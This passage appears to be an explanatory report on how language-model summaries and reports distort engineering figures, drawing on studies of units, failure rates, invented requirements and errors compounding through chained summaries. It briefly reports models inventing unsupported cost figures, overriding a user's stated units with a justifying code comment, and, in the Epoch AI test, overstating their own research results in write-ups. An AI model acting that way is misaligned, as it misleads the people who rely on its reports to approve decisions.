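| A shaft of 19.95 mm ± 0.02 in a hole of 20.00 mm ± 0.02 | A 20 mm shaft in a 20 mm hole | The gap of 0.01 to 0.09 mm that lets the shaft turn |
| A beam, supported at both ends, carries 10 tonnes spread evenly along it | The beam carries 10 tonnes | The same weight at the middle would double the greatest bending stress |
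| A cable breaks at 60 tonnes and has a safety factor of 3 | The cable holds 60 tonnes | The permitted load is only 20 tonnes |
| One failure per million hours of operation | A one-in-a-million chance of failure | In continuous use, the chance of failure over 25 years is about 20% |

The "± 0.02" in the first row is a tolerance, the amount by which a finished part may differ from its stated size. The safety factor is the load that would break the cable divided by the load the design permits. In each row, the summary's number appears in the report or is a correct rounding of one that does.

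### A failure rate without its period

A missing period can change whether a plan looks worthwhile. Suppose a design has a 0.4% chance of failure per year, has to last 25 years, and would cost its owner $200 million if it failed. If the chance is the same every year and doesn't depend on earlier years, the design survives all 25 years with probability 0.996²⁵, or about 90.5%. The chance that it fails at some point is therefore

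1 − 0.996²⁵ ≈ 9.5%

and the expected loss is 9.5% of $200 million, or about $19 million. A summary that gives "a 0.4% chance of failure" without "per year" implies an expected loss of only $0.8 million.

Now suppose the engineers propose a reinforcement that costs $5 million and halves the yearly risk to 0.2%. The two readers would calculate its value as follows:

| | From the full plan | From the summary |
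|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure without reinforcement | 9.5% | 0.4% |
| Chance of failure with reinforcement | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| Reduction in expected loss | $9.3 million | $0.4 million |
| Worth $5 million? | Yes | No |

This would be a decision flip, like those that Lee and colleagues measured with company filings. The size of the benefit depends on some simplifications. For example, the estimate counts a loss in 20 years the same as a loss today, although the later loss matters less to most owners. If the owner discounts future losses by 5% a year, the benefit falls to about $5.3 million and the decision becomes close, but the benefit is still about 13 times what the summary implies.

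A summary could also make the opposite mistake and turn the lifetime chance of 9.5% into "9.5% per year". That would imply a 92% chance of failure over 25 years, and the owner might reject a reasonable design.

### Evidence from engineering tasks

There is much less evidence about engineering than about finance. Cao and colleagues counted the wrong figures in summaries of company filings, but none of the engineering studies described below does the same for finished reports, and such a count may not exist.

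The closest work to a test of summaries of engineering documents is a demonstration, *A Large Language Model for Disaster Structural Reconnaissance Summarization* (Gao, Zhou and Mosalam, 2024). After a 2020 earthquake in Puerto Rico, engineers photographed damaged buildings and took notes on them. Gao and colleagues had an image-recognition program describe the damage in the photographs, combined its output with the engineers' notes, and had GPT-4 write a short report on each building. They judged the reports good but published only a few examples and no error rate.

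One of those examples, a report on a seven-story apartment building, contradicts itself. It describes two first-floor columns as severely damaged, then describes one as heavily damaged and the other as having minor damage. The first statement probably came from the engineers and the second from the image program. GPT-4 included both without noting the conflict, which could matter to someone deciding whether the building is safe to enter.

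In *StructureClaw*, Qin, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that uses a language model to turn a request into a computer model of a structure, such as a beam or a steel frame. Conventional engineering software then calculates the forces and movements, and the language model can write a report on the results. Only four of the 150 test tasks require a report.

For those four tasks, a program checks that the analysis data attached to the report match the current analysis almost exactly and include at least one number. This would catch a report that used results from an earlier design. But the program doesn't compare the figures in the report's sentences with the analysis, so a report could give the correct deflection of 12 millimeters in its attached data and an incorrect 21 millimeters in its text. Qin and colleagues don't treat the four tasks as general evidence about reporting.

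Their other results show that a report can be wrong before anyone summarizes it. In the 50 standard tasks, nine language models worked either with general instructions or with specialized guidance for the type of structure:

| Share of attempts | General instructions | Specialized guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Produced a model of the structure | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Model matched the reference | 25.0% | 84.1% |
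| Calculated results also matched | 24.4% | 83.6% |
| Met every requirement of the task | 22.0% | 82.9% |

To match the reference, a structural model needed the right geometry, supports, materials and loads, including the location and direction of each load. Most failures occurred at this stage. When the structure was right, the results were almost always right too, because conventional software did the calculations. A summary could therefore report the calculated forces accurately even though the structure was wrong. The matching rules were strict, though, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that some rejected models may have been valid alternatives.

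### Limits and conditions in manuals

*Extracting Formal Specifications from Documents Using LLMs for Automated Testing* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find the rules in technical manuals. The test used 37 documents about software for drones and self-driving cars, from which two experts had extracted 603 rules. The models had to write each rule as a logical formula that a testing program could check.

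Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 51.7% of the rules, GPT-4o 47.1% and Llama 3.1 405B 45.4%. Between 17% and 24% of the rules the models produced were wrong. The models did worst on some of the documents with the most rules. In one with 44 rules, no model found more than 15.

The models produced many formulas stating that some value must stay below a maximum, but they often missed requirements for more complicated behavior. In one example, the manual states that a drone "will climb or descend at up to 2.5m/s", and the model wrote one formula for climbing and another for descending. Li and colleagues call this correct but needlessly repetitive. But most of the manual pages describe a single flight mode, and neither formula specifies a mode. Someone who read the formulas without the manual might think the limit applied to every mode.

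In another example, the model invented numerical values for a setting. The manual describes an option that makes a drone face either the same way as the vehicle it is following or toward that vehicle, but doesn't give the option's values. The model assigned 0 to the first and 1 to the second. Readers would probably find this plausible, since software often uses 0 and 1 for two choices, but an engineer who relied on it could set the drone to face the wrong way.

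Li and colleagues improved the results by having the model first mark the sentences that contained rules, then convert each one into a formula. The best model's score rose to 71.6%, and a person could compare each formula with its sentence. The same approach might help with summaries, because a reviewer who sees "2.5 meters per second" beside its original sentence can quickly check whether it is a limit. The models in this study date from 2024, and newer ones would probably find more of the rules.

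### Estimates that look like requirements

*Trust at Your Own Peril* (Topcu, Husain and colleagues, 2025) examines documents written at the start of a project, when engineers decide what a system must do. It uses a teaching case about a fictional unmanned military vehicle called Bulldog, for which experts had already written planning documents. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude to write 52 short passages of the same kind.

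Many of the passages had to include two figures, a threshold (the minimum acceptable performance or the maximum acceptable cost) and a more ambitious objective. The researchers examined Claude's passages in detail because they most resembled the experts' writing, with a score of 0.99 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity. Its cost figures were nevertheless far from the experts':

| Cost | Experts: threshold | Experts: objective | Claude: threshold | Claude: objective |
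|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vehicle | $0.60 million | $0.50 million | $383 million | $351 million |
| Owning the whole fleet | $3,500 million | $3,000 million | $25 million | $15 million |

Claude's figure for the cost of one vehicle is about 640 times the experts' figure, and more than the price of an F-35 fighter jet. It is also about 15 times Claude's figure for the whole fleet. The two fleet costs differ 140-fold. The experts' covers 15 years and Claude's only 2021 to 2026, but the different periods can't explain a gap that large.

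The researchers asked for specific figures without supplying the information needed to calculate them, which tested whether Claude would refrain from giving unsupported numbers. Claude presented figures in the usual format for a requirement and even specified which year's dollars it was using. It could have replied that it had no basis for an estimate.

In more than half of its answers to 35 questions, Claude also wrote detailed requirements too early in the project. For example, where the experts wrote that the vehicle must comply with environmental laws and treaties, Claude wrote that it "shall" operate between −20 and +60 degrees Celsius, with no analysis to support the range.

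The study tested old models writing new text, not summaries, so it doesn't show how often current models invent figures when summarizing. But it does show a risk for anyone who reviews a plan from its summary. If a plan contains an unsupported cost of $383 million, a faithful summary will repeat it, probably without saying how the plan explained the figure or that it gave no explanation.

### Millimeters and micrometers

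Some units are not stated in the document. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *Enhancing Reasoning to Adapt Large Language Models for Domain-Specific Applications*, gave five models 25 drawing tasks related to computer chips. The models had to write code for a drawing program that measures in micrometers (thousandths of a millimeter) by default. The researchers deliberately specified many shapes in millimeters, so the models had to recall the program's default unit and convert.

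All the models struggled with this to some degree, and they made different wrong assumptions. One of the tasks was a circle with a radius of 10 millimeters. If a model converts correctly to the unit it has assumed, the program draws the circle at these sizes:

| Unit the model assumes | Models that made this mistake | Number in the code | Radius drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micrometers (correct) | | 10,000 | 10 millimeters |
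| Millimeters | Llama | 10 | 10 micrometers |
| Nanometers | Claude, sometimes | 10,000,000 | 10 meters |
| Meters | GPT-4o, occasionally | 0.01 | 10 nanometers |

The errors range from a thousand times too large to a million times too small. The Llama models sometimes retained the correct unit but treated the user's request for millimeters as a mistake. They then drew the shape without converting and added a code comment to justify this.

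The models date from 2024, and their task was to write code rather than a summary. But a design file may contain only the number 10,000 because the software sets the unit. A model summarizing the file has to supply the unit itself or find it elsewhere, which is harder than spotting an "in thousands" note above a table.

In a related experiment, GPT-4o described a finished, correct layout of two vertical connections joined by a strip of metal. It gave the size and position of each part but added a requirement for a space of 50 units between the connections and the ends of the strip. Following that requirement would make the strip too long. This is only one case, but it shows that a model can add a false requirement when describing a design, which is closer to summarizing than the drawing tasks are.

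### When one summary feeds another

Wen and Zhang then used GPT-4o's faulty description as instructions for new drawings. GPT-4o did not follow the added requirement and reproduced the original design, but OpenAI's o1-preview and Llama 3.1 405B each drew the strip at its original length in only one of five attempts. Whether the error carried over into the new drawings therefore depended partly on which model made them.

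In large organizations, people often make decisions from summaries of summaries. The invented failure rate could pass through several documents like this:

| Document | Text | Consistent with the previous document? |
|---|---|---|
| Design report | 0.4% chance of failure per year over 25 years, at a cost of $200 million | |
| Technical summary | 0.4% chance of failure, at a cost of $200 million | No, it omits the period |
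| Budget memo | Expected loss from failure of $0.8 million | Yes |
| Note to the board | Expected losses from failure are under $1 million | Yes |

Only the first summary contains a mistake, and the later documents follow logically from it. A checker who compared the board's note with the budget memo would find nothing wrong, and would have to return to the design report to find the mistake. The error also becomes harder to notice because the 0.4% figure, which might have prompted someone to ask "per what?", no longer appears.

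This happened in Gao and colleagues' demonstration, where GPT-4 used its reports on three buildings to write a summary for the area. The report on the seven-story building had given conflicting accounts of one column, but the area summary stated that the building had two severely damaged columns. The summary may be right, but its readers can't tell that the evidence conflicted.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, studied what happens when models process the same text many times. They had small models translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. In one chain, Llama 3.1 8B translated a news item through Thai. The original reported that a truck driver had received a fine after his load fell and wrecked a car worth £50,000. The amount changed as follows:

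| Round | What the text said about the amount |
|---|---|
| Original | The car was worth £50,000 |
| 2 | The car was worth up to £50,000 |
| 10 | A bus received a fine of $50,000 |
| 50 | A bus received $50,000 in compensation |
| 100 | A small car received $50,000 in compensation |

The digits "50,000" stayed the same through all 100 rounds, but the model changed almost everything else about the quantity. It first added a false qualifier, then changed the currency and attached the figure to something else. Every version would have passed a check that only searched for "50,000".

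Few office documents are translated a hundred times, and Thai was the hardest of the six languages tested. Translation through French preserved far more of the facts. The losses also depended on the settings. At a temperature close to zero, translations through French lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then remained stable. Models also lost facts without any translation, when they were told to rephrase English articles repeatedly while preserving the full meaning.

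Larger models do better, but they still damage documents over time. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounting and crystallography. They asked each model to make an edit and then undo it. For example, the model split an organization's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back in date order. A perfect model would recover the original, so any difference was an error.

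A scoring program for each field compared the meaning of the two versions. For a recipe, it would accept 0.2 kilograms of butter in place of 200 grams, but heavily penalize 800 grams. The table gives the average scores of the three best models, where 100 is a perfect match, and the share of runs in which at least one edit and its reversal had cost 10 points or more:

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a large drop after 20 edits |
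|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% |

On average, these models lost about a quarter of their score after 20 edits. Most of the loss came from a few large drops, while many edits did almost no harm. A reviewer who checked the document after two or three edits could therefore find it in good condition and wrongly conclude that the model was reliable. Scores fell further on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000 tokens, a length that is still short for an engineering report.

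The scores cover all the content, so they don't give an error rate for figures. Editing also differs from summarizing because an editor has to keep everything, while a summary leaves out most of its source and may contain only a dozen numbers. Still, the best models mostly failed by changing content rather than deleting it, and changed content is harder to notice. OpenAI's models improved from 14.7 to 71.5 on this test in 16 months, so models released since then probably do better.

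Keeping the original design report available to every model and person in the chain would avoid much of this problem, because each summary could draw on the report instead of the previous summary. This wouldn't help if the report itself was wrong.

### When the model also wrote the plan

Most evidence about summaries concerns documents the model did not write, such as company filings, published trials and court judgments. But a model may now design something, test it, write up the results and summarize them for a person who has to approve the next step. That person has to trust both the write-up and the summary.

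*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a method for training AI systems that worked as well as one in a recent paper they had never seen. In the human researchers' method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the models' best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement.

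The models' write-ups overstated these results. The article's subtitle answers the question in its title with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

If a write-up is overstated, comparing a summary with it won't reveal the overstatement, because the summary could repeat every figure and qualifier and still give a reviewer too favorable an impression. The reviewer would need the original measurements, and preferably someone to repeat the most important ones. But Epoch AI tested only one research problem. Its finding is about how the write-ups differed from the results, so it doesn't show whether a model adds further errors when it summarizes its own write-up.

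A model might summarize its own plan more accurately than someone else's. If it still has its earlier work, it can check why it chose a figure and whether that figure was a limit or an estimate. But it could also include something from that work that isn't in the plan. And if it misunderstood a unit when it wrote the plan, it might well repeat the mistake in the summary, so the two documents would agree.

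Plans also contain figures that nobody can check yet. Unlike a company's revenue for last year, a 0.4% yearly chance of failure depends on assumptions about loads, materials and maintenance. A summary can copy the 0.4% correctly but omit the assumption that someone will inspect the structure every year. Studies of company filings and medical trials reveal little about how often models drop such assumptions when summarizing their own plans.

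Researchers could test this by having several models write plans for the same projects, then having each model summarize its own plans and the others' without being told which model wrote each one. Engineers could count the limits, conditions and rates that each summary omitted or changed. If models were biased toward their own plans, their summaries of those plans would omit more unfavorable figures. The researchers would also need projects with known outcomes to tell whether the plans themselves were too optimistic.
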